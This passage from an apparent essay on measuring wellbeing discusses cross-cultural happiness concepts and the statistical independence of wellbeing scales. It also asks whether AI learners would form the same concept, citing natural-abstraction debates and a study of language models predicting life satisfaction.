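The ideals do not divide neatly between East and West. Interdependent happiness had the higher ideal rating in 21 countries and life satisfaction in 17, with no clear difference in 11. Life satisfaction tended to be rated higher where people value expressing themselves over keeping the peace (a correlation of 0.64). Krys and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on only two traditions. They left out spirituality, which research connects with wellbeing in Africa and Latin America, and the Latin American ideal of being charming, gracious and hospitable.

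### Definitions of happiness and words for feelings

Researchers can also let people define happiness for themselves. Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016), in *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, collected definitions from 2,799 adults in 12 countries and emphasised two common themes, inner harmony and connection with other people. In *Conceptions of Happiness and Unhappiness among Italian Psychology Undergraduates*, the areas of life that the 216 Italians mentioned most were relationships, family and health, and the states of mind they mentioned most were harmony, satisfaction, optimism and positive emotions.

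None of the 12 countries was in East Asia, so harmony is part of how people outside that region think of happiness too. Italians also put it ahead of satisfaction, yet the most widely used scale measures satisfaction. The standard scales therefore leave out some of what Westerners themselves mean by happiness.

But harmony may mean different things to different people. *Psychometric properties of the Harmony in Life Scale* describes harmony in Eastern philosophy as a favourable relation among different things, and in African contexts as a matter of social relationships. An Italian who answers "harmony" might mean peace of mind, while a Ghanaian might mean that her relatives are on good terms. Researchers who count these as the same answer will overstate how much the two people agree.

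Uchida and another psychologist, Shinobu Kitayama, asked American and Japanese students for words related to happiness, then had other students sort the words into groups. The same groups appeared in both countries, including personal achievement, social harmony and social disruption. But 98% of the American words described something desirable, compared with about 70% of the Japanese ones. The rest of the Japanese words concerned things like the disruption one person's happiness might cause. Pleasant feelings were closely connected with achievement for the Americans and with social harmony for the Japanese.

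Dictionaries provide evidence from far more places. In 2019 the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared emotion words in 2,474 languages by looking for words that can mean two different emotions. Persian has a word that can mean grief or regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that can mean grief or anxiety. If many languages use one word for two emotions, their speakers probably regard the two as similar. The patterns varied widely, and were more similar in language families that were geographically close. But in every language family, the main divisions were between pleasant and unpleasant emotions and between excited and calm ones.

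This is good evidence that people everywhere distinguish pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. It is much weaker evidence about wellbeing, because people can make that distinction without thinking that pleasant feelings are what makes a life good.

### Life satisfaction in small-scale societies

National surveys often miss people who live mainly by farming, herding, fishing or gathering and use little money. In a 2024 study, Eric Galbraith and colleagues surveyed 2,966 members of Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, although annual income at most of the sites was below $1,000 per person. At several sites the average was above 8, higher than in most rich countries.

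These results conflict with the pattern among countries, where average satisfaction was 4.3 in those with the lowest human development. Poverty may do less harm to satisfaction where neighbours are equally poor and people can get food and housing without cash. People in these communities may also have adapted to hardship, as Sen would suspect, or they may use the rating scale differently.

The survey shows that a question about life satisfaction is not just a proxy for money, but it does not show what the respondents think a good life consists of.

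### How much happiness people want

Some people want only a moderate amount of happiness. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) argue that seeking the maximum is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They reanalysed the ideals of life satisfaction from the 49 countries, together with an older survey of 41 countries by Diener and colleagues.

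In the 49 countries, 97% of participants thought it ideal to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter did not want to be any happier than they were, even though they could have been. Ideals were higher in more individualist, educated and technologically advanced countries. Across both surveys, a combined index of these characteristics correlated at 0.51 with ideal satisfaction among equally satisfied countries. Latin Americans, for example, were about as satisfied as northwestern Europeans but had lower ideals.

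Differences in how people use the scale probably do not explain this. People in less developed countries tend to choose extreme answers more often, which should have raised the ideals they reported. Krys and colleagues suggest that a mild climate, few diseases and few natural disasters once allowed northwestern Europeans to think about more than survival. The correlations fit this explanation, but northwestern European countries also share much of their history, religion and wealth, so comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of climate.

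A bigger problem is that participants may have taken an "ideal or perfect person" to mean either someone with a perfect life or someone with a perfect character. Anyone who values modesty or self-improvement might think a perfect person would never be fully satisfied. Their answer would then be about virtue, and they might still think more satisfaction would be good for themselves. Participants also did not have to choose between satisfaction and anything else, so their answers do not show what they would give up for it.

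Krys and colleagues find similar doubts about happiness in religion and philosophy. Buddhists teach that craving causes suffering, so endlessly pursuing happiness is likely to fail. In some Islamic thought, happiness can distract people from the right path. In Japan, people may worry that their happiness will trouble others. Krys and colleagues also cite four beliefs behind an aversion to happiness: that happiness makes bad events more likely, that pursuing it makes someone a worse person, that having it harms the happy person and others, and that pursuing it is bad for others.

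All four beliefs concern what happiness leads to or how it affects someone's character. A woman who hides her joy because she thinks it will bring bad luck may still think joy is good for her. The beliefs therefore show that people disagree about whether to pursue happiness, but these people could agree that it is part of a person's wellbeing.

### A shared core or different concepts

People everywhere may have much the same concept of wellbeing, centred on pleasant feeling, health and close relationships, with cultures giving these different weights. Or they may have different concepts that happen to overlap. The positive correlations in all 63 countries fit both interpretations, because harmony and personal happiness can go together even where people disagree about which matters. The low correlation in Indonesia does not settle the question either, because a bad translation could have produced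 it.

People's unprompted answers are better evidence. Relationships are prominent in the definitions from 12 countries. American and Japanese students sorted their words into the same groups but connected pleasant feelings with different groups. We would expect this if they shared the same parts of a good life but weighted them differently. The evidence is strongest for relationships and pleasant feelings. Health ranks high among the Italians, but neither the Japanese nor the American happiness scale includes a direct question about it.

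If people differed only in how much weight they give each good, they should recognise one another's goods as good, even those they care less about. This is doubtful for ordinariness. Someone who wants to stand out may see no benefit in being just as happy as everyone else, and could be disappointed by it. She might still agree that it is good not to be envied or left out. Ordinariness would then be a means to good relationships, which she also values, and the disagreement would be about how to get them. Researchers have not separated these possibilities, because they have asked people whether they are doing as well as others, but not why that would matter.

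Families are a harder case for a shared concept of wellbeing. Krys and colleagues cite research finding that many people outside the West think first of their family when they consider quality of life. A mother who says that life is going well because her children are thriving may mean that their success is good for her. Or she may mean that the family is doing well, and see little point in asking about her own share. In that case she is judging the family's wellbeing rather than giving relationships more weight within her own.

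## How independent the measures are of one another

Measures developed in different countries and from different ideas of a good life tend to rank people in a similar order. This agreement is evidence about wellbeing only to the extent that the measures' errors are independent. Most depend on what one person writes on one occasion, so they can share errors. Researchers still find agreement when they use reports from friends and relatives, or facts about where people live, but usually less.

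### When agreement is evidence

If several witnesses describe the same robbery, we have good reason to believe them, unless they heard the story from one another or someone paid them to tell it. In *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Coko compares this with the best-known case of agreement in physics, Jean Perrin's early twentieth-century argument that molecules exist.

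Perrin described thirteen ways to work out how many molecules are in a mole, a fixed quantity of a substance (about 18 grams for water). Three used his own experiments on the heights, movements and rotations of tiny particles suspended in liquid. Others used phenomena as different as the behaviour of gases and the blue of the sky. They all gave roughly the same number, which would be an astonishing coincidence if there were no molecules. Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, quotes Perrin's conclusion that this agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

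According to Coko, the argument was strong partly because the methods relied on different theories and scientists had developed them separately. The methods also produced closely matching numbers. Wellbeing measures only correlate, and they could do so because they share an error or because they measure different things that tend to occur together.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains why shared errors matter. If three methods each have a one-in-five chance of giving a false result and they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008, or one in 125. If they all depend on the same assumption and fail whenever it is false, the chance is still one in five.

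Biologists once made this mistake about group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of animals over others. Biologists with different opinions about it built twelve mathematical models, nearly all of which implied that it would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles in a laboratory and found that it could overwhelm selection between individuals. He also found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included them all. Wimsatt adds that critics of IQ tests similarly complain that the tests agree because they are not truly independent.

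Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, goes further and denies that agreement between methods has any special value as evidence. On a common account, a second method adds support if it is better than chance and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Hudson objects that a trivially altered repeat of the same experiment could then pass as a second method, so a scientist could keep adding support just by repeating the experiment. He thinks the account ignores causes that two methods share and that have nothing to do with the truth. That is a good reason to find out how much error the methods share, but their agreement can still provide some evidence once we allow for the shared error.

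### What ten overlapping scales are worth

Suppose that each of *n* scales measures wellbeing with some error, that the errors are equally large, and that any two of them correlate at ρ. Averaging the scales shrinks the variance of the error to (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n* of what it is for one scale. With independent errors it would shrink to 1/*n*. The number of independent scales that would do equally well is therefore

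*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten scales whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5 = 1.8 independent scales, so all ten together provide less information than two independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Two scales are worth | Ten scales are worth | A thousand scales are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | just under 2 |
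| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row covers the trivial repeats that worried Hudson. A repeat with exactly the same errors as the original adds nothing, however often someone runs it. The table also shows that two scales with unrelated errors are better than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.5.

Unfortunately, researchers cannot work out ρ from the correlation between two scales. If *v* is the share of the variation in each scale that reflects wellbeing, and the errors are unrelated to wellbeing, then

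correlation between the scales = *v* + (1 − *v*)ρ

Margolis and colleagues measured five accounts of wellbeing, and the average correlation between them was almost exactly 0.64. That could mean that 64% of the variation in each measure reflects wellbeing and the errors are independent. But the correlation would also be 0.64 if only 28% reflected wellbeing and the errors correlated at 0.5, because 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64.

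Margolis and colleagues checked one possible source of shared error, people's tendency to present themselves favourably. Scores on their questionnaire for this tendency correlated with all five accounts, from 0.25 for wealth, looks, sex and status to 0.48 for eudaimonia and 0.49 for pleasant feeling. Holding the tendency constant would lower the correlation between pleasant feeling and eudaimonia from 0.62 to 0.50. This adjustment probably removes too much, since the questionnaire includes statements such as "I am very confident of my judgments", which someone whose life is going well might honestly agree with.

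### Several traits measured by several methods

Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper set out a way to separate real agreement from shared-method error. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. Suppose people rate their own life satisfaction and pleasant feelings, and a friend of each person rates the same two things. These numbers are invented but realistic:

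| Pair of ratings | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different raters | Her own and her friend's ratings of her life satisfaction | 0.42 |
| Different traits, same rater | Her own ratings of her life satisfaction and pleasant feelings | 0.64 |
| Different traits, different raters | Her own rating of her life satisfaction and her friend's rating of her pleasant feelings | 0.26 |

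The correlation between life satisfaction and pleasant feeling drops from 0.64 when one person rates both to 0.26 when a friend rates one of them, so much of the 0.64 comes from having one rater. The 0.26 is also lower than the 0.42 correlation between two people's ratings of the same trait, which suggests that life satisfaction and pleasant feeling are different things. If they were the same, it would make no difference which one the friend rated.

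If the friend is as accurate as the woman herself, and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the traits without any error is 0.26 / 0.42 = 0.62. When researchers apply Spearman's formula to her ratings alone, with a reliability of 0.80 for each, they get a higher figure, 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80, because the formula doesn't remove the effect of her rating habits.

*Discriminant validity of well-being measures* (Lucas, Diener and Suh, 1996) applied the design to three sets of data, measuring life satisfaction, pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings, optimism and self-esteem. In one study, participants answered twice, two years apart, and people who knew them also rated them. In another, participants answered two different scales for each of the five. Life satisfaction was distinguishable from pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which were also distinguishable from each other. Life satisfaction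 was also distinguishable from optimism and self-esteem. If it had not been, a generally positive view of oneself could have explained the answers to all of these scales.

### Ratings by friends and relatives

A meta-analysis of 44 samples (8,897 people) found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and ratings by others who knew them. If both kinds of rating are equally accurate and their errors are independent, about 42% of the variation in each reflects real differences between people. Agreement was higher for life satisfaction and happiness than for feelings, and lowest for unpleasant feelings, which are perhaps easier to hide. It was also higher for older people, for scales with more questions, and when several others rated the same person.

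Zou, Schimmack and Gere (*The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, 2013) studied 335 students in Toronto and both of their parents. Each of the 1,005 participants rated their own past six months and those of the other two family members on life satisfaction, satisfaction with six areas of life, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings. They filled in the questionnaires in separate rooms. When rating someone else, they were asked to answer as that person would. For example, a son might rate how far his father thinks his life is close to his ideal in most ways.

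Different raters agreed on all four measures, with correlations of at least 0.25. Of the 24 correlations between different measures by different raters, 22 were lower than the correlations between raters on the same measure. This matches Lucas and colleagues' earlier finding that the measures are related but each captures something the others don't.

Zou and colleagues estimate that 29% to 38% of the variation in one person's rating on one measure is valid. People's ratings of themselves were no more valid than a single relative's ratings of them. If a third of the variation in each rating is valid and the errors are independent, averaging three people's ratings of the same person raises the valid share to about 60%. But mothers and fathers agreed with each other about the student more than either agreed with the student about the other parent. Zou and colleagues conclude that parents share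 some errors, perhaps because they talk to each other about their children.

The students' and parents' answers about their own life satisfaction had reliabilities of 0.83 to 0.89, yet only 36% of the variation reflected what the different raters agreed on. So about half of the variation was consistent within a person's own answers but not reflected in the family's ratings. If all of that came from answering habits that affect every questionnaire equally, the errors would correlate at about 0.77, and ten questionnaires from one person would be worth about 1.3 independent ones. That is an extreme case, because some of the variation may reflect true things that relatives don't know about, such as a secret affair or a private grief.

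The estimate of one third could also be too high, because Zou and colleagues count whatever the raters agree on as valid. If everyone at home calls a daughter "the happy one", both parents might rate her highly on every measure, and she might describe herself the same way. This could help explain why the balance of feelings accounted for about 80% of the variation in wellbeing in their model, compared with a third to a half in other research. Their words for feelings were also very general, such as "good" and "bad", which are close to a judgement of life as a whole.

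Schupbach proposes that a new method is valuable if it can rule out another explanation for the agreement so far. A friend's rating of a woman's wellbeing helps rule out the possibility that she just likes high numbers. It does less to rule out the possibility that she tells everyone she is fine, because her friend has heard the same story. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of this account for agreement between theoretical models, such as models of group selection, but questionnaires and friends' reports are measurements.

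Ratings by others are still uncommon. Gere and Schimmack (2011) note that research on personality and wellbeing has measured both almost exclusively with self-ratings. The study of all five accounts is one example. Margolis and colleagues suggest that acquaintances could instead judge whether someone has fulfilled their creative potential, or is attractive and of high status.

### Evidence from places, bodies and behaviour

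*Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being* (Oswald and Wu, 2010) tested answers about life satisfaction against facts that people's moods on the day of an interview can't affect, such as how much sunshine a state gets. Between 2005 and 2008, a health survey asked 1.3 million Americans how satisfied they were with their lives, on a four-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". The paper compared the states after adjusting for people's income, age, sex, race, education, marriage and employment.

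They then compared the results with an earlier ranking of the 50 states that used no survey answers about wellbeing. It covered conditions such as sunshine, coastline, air quality, violent crime, commuting time and local taxes. Economists weight each condition using wages and house prices. If people can move freely, a pleasant place can keep its residents despite low wages and expensive houses, while employers in an unpleasant place have to pay people more to stay. Wages and house prices therefore indicate how much sunshine or clean air is worth to people.

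The correlation across the states was 0.6. New York came last on both measures, but some states matched badly:

| State | Satisfaction compared with Alabama, in points on a 1–4 scale | Rank on living conditions, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | +0.033 | 8 |
| Hawaii | +0.011 | 38 |
| Wyoming | −0.013 | 1 |
| California | −0.076 | 42 |
| New York | −0.088 | 50 |

Louisiana's first place is surprising because Hurricane Katrina struck the state in 2005. It had also done well before the storm, though Oswald and Wu warn that the people who left afterwards were probably not typical. The ranking of living conditions used 1990 data, and changes since then may have weakened the match.

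This comparison is much more independent than one between two questionnaires, but it compares states, and the most and least satisfied states differ by only 0.12 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation among individuals. Five of the eight most satisfied states are in the South, so a regional habit of giving cheerful answers could explain part of the match. The ranking of living conditions used no opinions about wellbeing, but its weights came from what people are willing to pay for, which makes it closer to a measure of fulfilled desires than to a neutral standard. A desire theorist would therefore find its agreement with life satisfaction more encouraging than a hedonist would.

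Physiological measures agree less closely with people's answers. Oswald and Wu cite a correlation of 0.3 between wellbeing and the difference in electrical activity between the two sides of the brain, along with research linking happiness to blood pressure. They accept that a sceptic could say these results prove only that the answers are not random. Nobody can tell from a blood-pressure reading how happy someone is, so when the reading and the person's answer conflict, there is little reason to trust the reading more.

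Evidence about behaviour is also limited. Nave, Sherman and Funder, cited by Margolis and colleagues, found that scores for general happiness and for Ryff's six dimensions had similar correlations with people's social behaviour, their reputations and clinicians' judgements of their personalities. This supports treating those two scales alike, but, as with PERMA, a scale that focused more on creative achievement might have had different correlations. In a study of 136 college students, Sandvik, Diener and Seidlitz found that a single factor fitted both self-reports and measures that did not depend on self-report. A habit of choosing high numbers cannot easily explain that result, but the factor need not be a single cause.

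### The shared ancestry of the scales

Perrin's thirteen methods had separate histories. Many of the leading wellbeing scales have the same history. Diener, Suh and colleagues (1999), in *Subjective Well-Being*, reviewed three decades of research, and all four of them worked at the University of Illinois. Diener (2018) counts more than 170,000 articles that have mentioned subjective wellbeing since that review. Many later scales and surveys have links to the same researchers or to one another:

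| Measure | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction With Life Scale and SPANE | Diener and colleagues |
| Pleasant feeling in the study of all five accounts | A 1984 list of emotions by Diener and Robert Emmons, with three calmer emotions added |
| Life satisfaction in the same study | A new scale, but its statement about wanting to change many things in one's life reverses one from the Satisfaction With Life Scale |
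| The American happiness scale in the 63-country study | Sonja Lyubomirsky, who also worked on the study of all five accounts, and Heidi Lepper |
| The World Happiness Report's ladder and the Global Flourishing Study | Different research teams, but Gallup collects the answers for both |

The scales also share a language and a type of participant. Researchers wrote most of them in English, and the 136 people in Sandvik's study were students, as were most participants in the studies of 16, 49 and 63 countries. Few students are widowed, chronically ill or retired, so studies of students can all miss the same circumstances in which satisfaction, feelings and friendship diverge. This is less of a problem for life satisfaction, because national surveys have measured it in people of all ages.

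Common origins make it more likely that one oversight affects many scales, as happened with the models of group selection. If the first researchers neglected harmony or family, their students and translators may have neglected them too. Researchers with common origins can still disagree. Schimmack wrote a book with Diener, but argues on his blog, Replication Index, that feelings and life satisfaction reflect different conceptions of wellbeing and that researchers should keep them separate.

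Researchers can also create agreement when they test a new scale. They usually check whether it correlates with an established one, often the Satisfaction With Life Scale, and may revise or abandon it if it doesn't. Hitokoto and Uchida expected their Japanese scale to correlate with life satisfaction, and Anand and colleagues dropped questions about capabilities that did not help to predict it. A later correlation between such scales is partly a result of how researchers chose the questions. Coko describes a rival reading of Perrin's work in which Perrin used his most reliable method to calibrate the others. On that reading, the other methods' agreement with it is not evidence that it was right.

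The ICECAP-A is one of the more independent questionnaires, because health economists based it on interviews with the British public. Its correlations with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, from 0.45 to 0.68, are better evidence of agreement than a similar correlation between two of Diener's scales. But the same people answered both questionnaires, so their answering habits could have affected both scores. National comparisons avoid this problem when one measure uses records instead of answers. For example, the Human Development Index has a correlation of 0.79 with average life satisfaction, and the two measures differ in both method and origin.

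### Goods that cause one another

Even if every measure were accurate, health, friendship, income and mood could rise and fall together because each affects the others. Illness makes it harder to work and see friends. Friends can help someone find a job, income pays for a doctor, and people in a good mood are easier to befriend.

Weak effects are enough to produce strong correlations. Suppose we score all four goods in the same units, and each good increases by 0.2 points for every point of each of the others:

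health = 0.2 × (friendship + income + mood) + luck in health

The other three goods follow the same rule, and the four kinds of luck are independent and vary equally. Adding the four equations gives

total = 0.6 × total + total luck

so the total is 2.5 times the total luck. Subtracting one equation from another shows that the difference between any two goods is only 1 / 1.2 = 0.83 times the difference in luck. The mutual effects magnify what the goods have in common and shrink the differences between them. The correlation between any two goods is

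(2.5² − 0.83²) / (2.5² + 3 × 0.83²) = 0.67

The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 3 × 0.67 ≈ 3 out of a total of 4, so one combination of the four goods accounts for about 75% of the variation. Margolis and colleagues found about 72% for their five accounts of wellbeing. In this example, however, the four goods are correlated because they affect one another, not because a general wellbeing causes them.

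To tell whether the goods affect one another or only share a common cause, researchers have to see what happens when one of them changes. In the example, where the goods affect one another, a treatment that directly improves health by one point would eventually improve it by 1.25 points and each of the other goods by 0.42. If the four goods only shared a common cause, such as a sunny temperament, the treatment would improve health and leave the others unchanged. Surveys that question the same people for several years, such as the Global Flourishing Study, can show which changes come first, although an illness and a later loss of a friendship may still both result from something else.

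### Bishop's account

The philosopher Michael Bishop argues in his 2015 book *The Good Life* that wellbeing is this kind of self-sustaining cluster, which he calls a positive causal network. For example, a teacher who enjoys her work prepares good lessons, so her pupils do well and her colleagues admire her. This makes her more confident, and she enjoys the work even more. A network can include feelings, attitudes, character traits and accomplishments, and the stronger a person's networks are, the more wellbeing they have.

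On Bishop's account, so many scales correlate because each measures part of the same network, and psychologists who study different parts can all be studying wellbeing. Margolis and colleagues list Bishop among the defenders of pluralism about wellbeing, the view that it has several parts. But in his account the parts also belong to one thing, as the heart and lungs belong to one body, which gives some support to the view that wellbeing is one thing.

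The main objection is that showing how things cause one another does not show which of them are good in themselves. Income may help keep the teacher's network going, but most people would say that money is good for her only because of what she can do with it. A hedonist could accept every causal claim Bishop makes and still say that the teacher's friendships and accomplishments benefit her only by making her feel good. Someone who follows Aristotle could also accept those claims, but say that her good feelings are mostly a sign that she is living well.

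Bishop could reply that it is a mistake to look for the one part of the network that matters, because wellbeing, like the health of a body, may not lie in any single part. This reply works well for the teacher, whose feelings, friendships and achievements support one another, but it is less convincing when they don't. A dying man may spend a joyful last afternoon with his daughter that leads to no further confidence, friendship or success. Bishop can count the afternoon as a fragment of a network, and so as some wellbeing, but the joy seems good for the man whether or not it could ever have been part of a larger network.

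A swindler's success can also sustain itself. His money buys him admirers, their admiration makes him more confident, and his confidence helps him find new victims. If he enjoys and values all this, Bishop may have to say that he is doing well, though also doing wrong. Many hedonists would agree, but anyone who thinks that acting well is part of living well would not. Measuring the strength of his network more accurately would not settle the disagreement.

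## From agreement among people to agreement among other learners

The argument that other learners, including AI systems, would also arrive at the concept of wellbeing is weaker than it looks. All the observers so far are human, and a learner can predict people's answers well without any single concept of what is good for them. Language models estimate people's satisfaction with some consistent errors, but they learned to do this from human writing. Even if a learner's concept of wellbeing matched the human one for ordinary lives, it could differ greatly for extreme ones.

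### The argument and its first two premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Separate measures of wellbeing agree.
2. The best explanation is a real pattern in human lives.
3. Learners that predict the world economically, using few variables, find such patterns.
4. Different learners would therefore form the concept of wellbeing.

The first premise is only loosely true. Corrected correlations between the five accounts of wellbeing ran from 0.50 to 0.79, and shared error probably explains some of that correlation. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues for building AI that actively supports flourishing, makes a stronger claim. It says that the parts of a good life vary with culture "while still generating convergent constructs", and cites the Global Flourishing Study. But that study asked everyone the same twelve questions, so it couldn't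 test whether different cultures would arrive at similar questions, and the answers were much more closely related in some places than in others.

The second premise is easier to accept because relatives' ratings and official records also agree with people's answers to some extent. Together, the first two premises establish a pattern, but it may contain several different things, and the premises don't establish which of them are good for people. If a learner found a network of goods that affect one another, Michael Bishop would say it had found wellbeing, while a hedonist would say it had found pleasant feelings and some of their causes.

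### Natural abstractions

The third premise resembles a proposal about abstractions by the AI researcher John Wentworth. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details and keeps what is useful for prediction. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but an engineer predicting its effect on the rest of a machine needs to know little more than the angle it has turned.

*Natural Abstraction*, a short online guide, divides Wentworth's hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use. In a standard example, a gas affects a thermometer through the average energy of its molecules rather than the path of any one of them, so temperature is useful to anyone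 predicting the thermometer's reading.

Wellbeing does not fit this description very well. A woman's health affects her employer, her income affects the shops she uses, and her mood affects her colleagues. Few of her effects on others depend on her total wellbeing. Some large decisions, such as whether to emigrate or leave a marriage, may depend on how she judges her life as a whole. But a learner predicting those decisions would need a concept of life satisfaction, not of what is ultimately good for her.

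Bad weather is a similar case. Rain, wind and cold often come together in a British winter, and people find it useful to have one name for them. Forecasters predict the weather from temperature, pressure and humidity, without a variable for how bad it is. They would want one only if they also had to predict how people would react to the weather.

Wentworth argues that the things people value are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether human values themselves are. People value trees, friends and health, and a learner predicting the world around people needs some concept of each, but it does not need to work out how much each contributes to a good life. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than human values to be natural abstractions, but he accepts that even these may be specific to places where most minds are human.

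Another participant in this debate compares a sphere with the shape of a human body. Most alien civilisations would have a concept of a sphere. Hardly any would have thought of the human shape on their own, but any that dealt with people would soon remember it. Wellbeing may be more like the human shape. Even if aliens had never needed the concept before, those who studied us would probably learn what we mean by it, as an anthropologist learns what counts as an insult.

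This distinction matters for the self-flagellating monk. An observer who knew how much pain he feels, how satisfied he is and how much he wants an austere life could predict his day. Whether he is well off is a separate question, and answering it would not improve the prediction.

### Convergent abstractions

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit (2026) proposes a more modest alternative, comparing concepts to the bodies of sea animals. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have similar shapes despite very different ancestors, because all of them had to move fast through water. The shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no backbone, look nothing like sharks.

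On this hypothesis, learners form similar concepts when they have similar data, do similar things and face similar pressures, such as the need to save memory. Their agreement can be real and useful but still disappear when one of these conditions changes.

Kulveit's main example comes from image recognition. A standard classifier, a program that labels pictures, labels ordinary photographs of apples as people do. But someone can change a photograph so slightly that people barely notice, and the classifier will then confidently label the apple a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches the human one on natural photographs but differs elsewhere. The difference can appear even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. If an image is adjusted until the classifier rates it as apple-like as possible, the result is not what people would choose as the best example of an apple.

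Fort and colleagues reduced the problem by training classifiers on several versions of each picture, from sharp to very coarse, and requiring the same label for all of them. The altered pictures that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, an elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. Kulveit concludes that a human-like concept of an elephant depends on the learner's design as well as on the pictures it learns from.

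Some readers objected to Kulveit's essay. One argued that nearly every learner is under pressure to predict accurately and save resources, so a concept that depended only on those pressures would still be natural in the strong sense. The reader guessed that "good", as people understand it, does not depend only on those pressures.

Another reader pointed out that whether things group together depends on how we describe them. Colours with similar amounts of red, green and blue are often far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. A defender of natural abstractions replied that researchers avoid this problem by using information theory, which does not depend on how things are described.

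That reply works when two descriptions contain the same information, but wellbeing researchers choose which questions to ask, and leaving a question out removes information. Life satisfaction grouped with feelings in studies of individuals, but with prosperity in a study of national indicators. Changing the mathematics would not settle which grouping is the natural one, because the two kinds of study recorded different things, one about people and the other about countries.

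### What human agreement can support

Kulveit notes that most evidence for natural abstractions would also fit convergent ones, because convergence is the weaker claim. Evidence for convergent abstractions does not necessarily support natural ones, because similar learners may share a concept due to their similarity rather than the structure of the world.

Throughout the wellbeing evidence, agreement might reflect what the researchers have in common. Japanese and American psychologists have different ideas of a good life, but they have the same kind of brain, need food and company, and have read many of the same journals. Comparing their scales is like training two classifiers of the same design on photographs from different countries. If both recognise apples, the concept does not depend on which country the photographs came from, but it might still depend on the classifiers' design.

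The evidence can support the claim that people who live in different places form overlapping concepts of wellbeing, but it cannot show that a learner with a different body, or no body, would form the same concept. We would expect people to agree whether or not such a learner would form it, so finding more agreement in a seventieth country would not help to settle the question.

### Predicting answers and judging what is good

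A language model could correctly guess how people rate their lives without having a concept of wellbeing. Predicting what people report is a different task from judging what is good for them, and a learner could make those predictions using several variables, with no single variable that represents wellbeing.

The results for the five accounts suggest that if a learner could store only one number about each person, the best choice would be a weighted average of the five measures, which would preserve about 72% of their variation. A second number would preserve about another 12%, and a third about 8%. A learner with very little memory would therefore end up with something like a general wellbeing score. A learner with plenty of memory would do better to keep the measures separate, and could still calculate the average from them. Modern language models have plenty of memory, so saving memory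 is only a weak reason for them to rely on one score.

The two tasks can also require a learner to treat the same fact in opposite ways. If people in one country mark every answer low out of modesty, a learner should include the modesty when predicting their answers but correct for it when judging how well they are doing. Similarly, the best prediction for the woman who left school at ten is that she will rate her life 8 out of 10, but Sen and a life-satisfaction theorist disagree about whether she is as well off as other people who answer 8.

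Researchers can correct a learner's predictions of a woman's survey answers much more easily than its judgments of how good her life is for her. If the learner predicts 5 and she answers 8, the prediction was wrong. No survey contains the correct answer to how good her life is for her, so a model trained only to match survey answers would never learn from its mistakes about that.

### How well language models predict life satisfaction

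Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six models on data from 93,901 World Values Survey participants in 66 countries and territories. For each person, the model received a profile that included age, country, job, income group, recent hardships, religion and trust in other people, but left out answers about happiness and life satisfaction. The model then had to predict the life satisfaction rating, from 1 to 10, that the person would most likely choose.

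All six models predicted higher satisfaction for people with higher incomes. They slightly exaggerated the difference, and their predictions varied much less than people's real answers. The table's second column gives the rise in satisfaction for each of ten income steps.

| Source | Rise per income step | Spread within income groups, compared with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 0.217 | – |
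| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 24% narrower |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 53% narrower |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 55% narrower |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 56% narrower |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 59% narrower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 60% narrower |

The narrow spread is not necessarily a failure to understand people, because anyone who guesses from incomplete information does best by staying fairly close to the average. If the best available guesses correlate with the real answers at 0.5, they should have only half the spread. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions fitted to the survey also produced predictions with too little spread. The narrow spread is a problem mainly for researchers who want to use the predictions in place of a survey, because they would find too few miserable people.

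People's answers vary more among the poor than among the better off, and the models largely reproduced this pattern. At the lowest income step, the spread was 45% above average for people and 58% for Claude Sonnet 5. Powdthavee then used 2,000 of the profiles to investigate the source of Claude's pattern. Raising only the stated income increased predicted satisfaction but did not steadily narrow the spread. Deleting income from the profiles left the pattern almost unchanged, because other details, such as hardship and employment, were enough to produce it.

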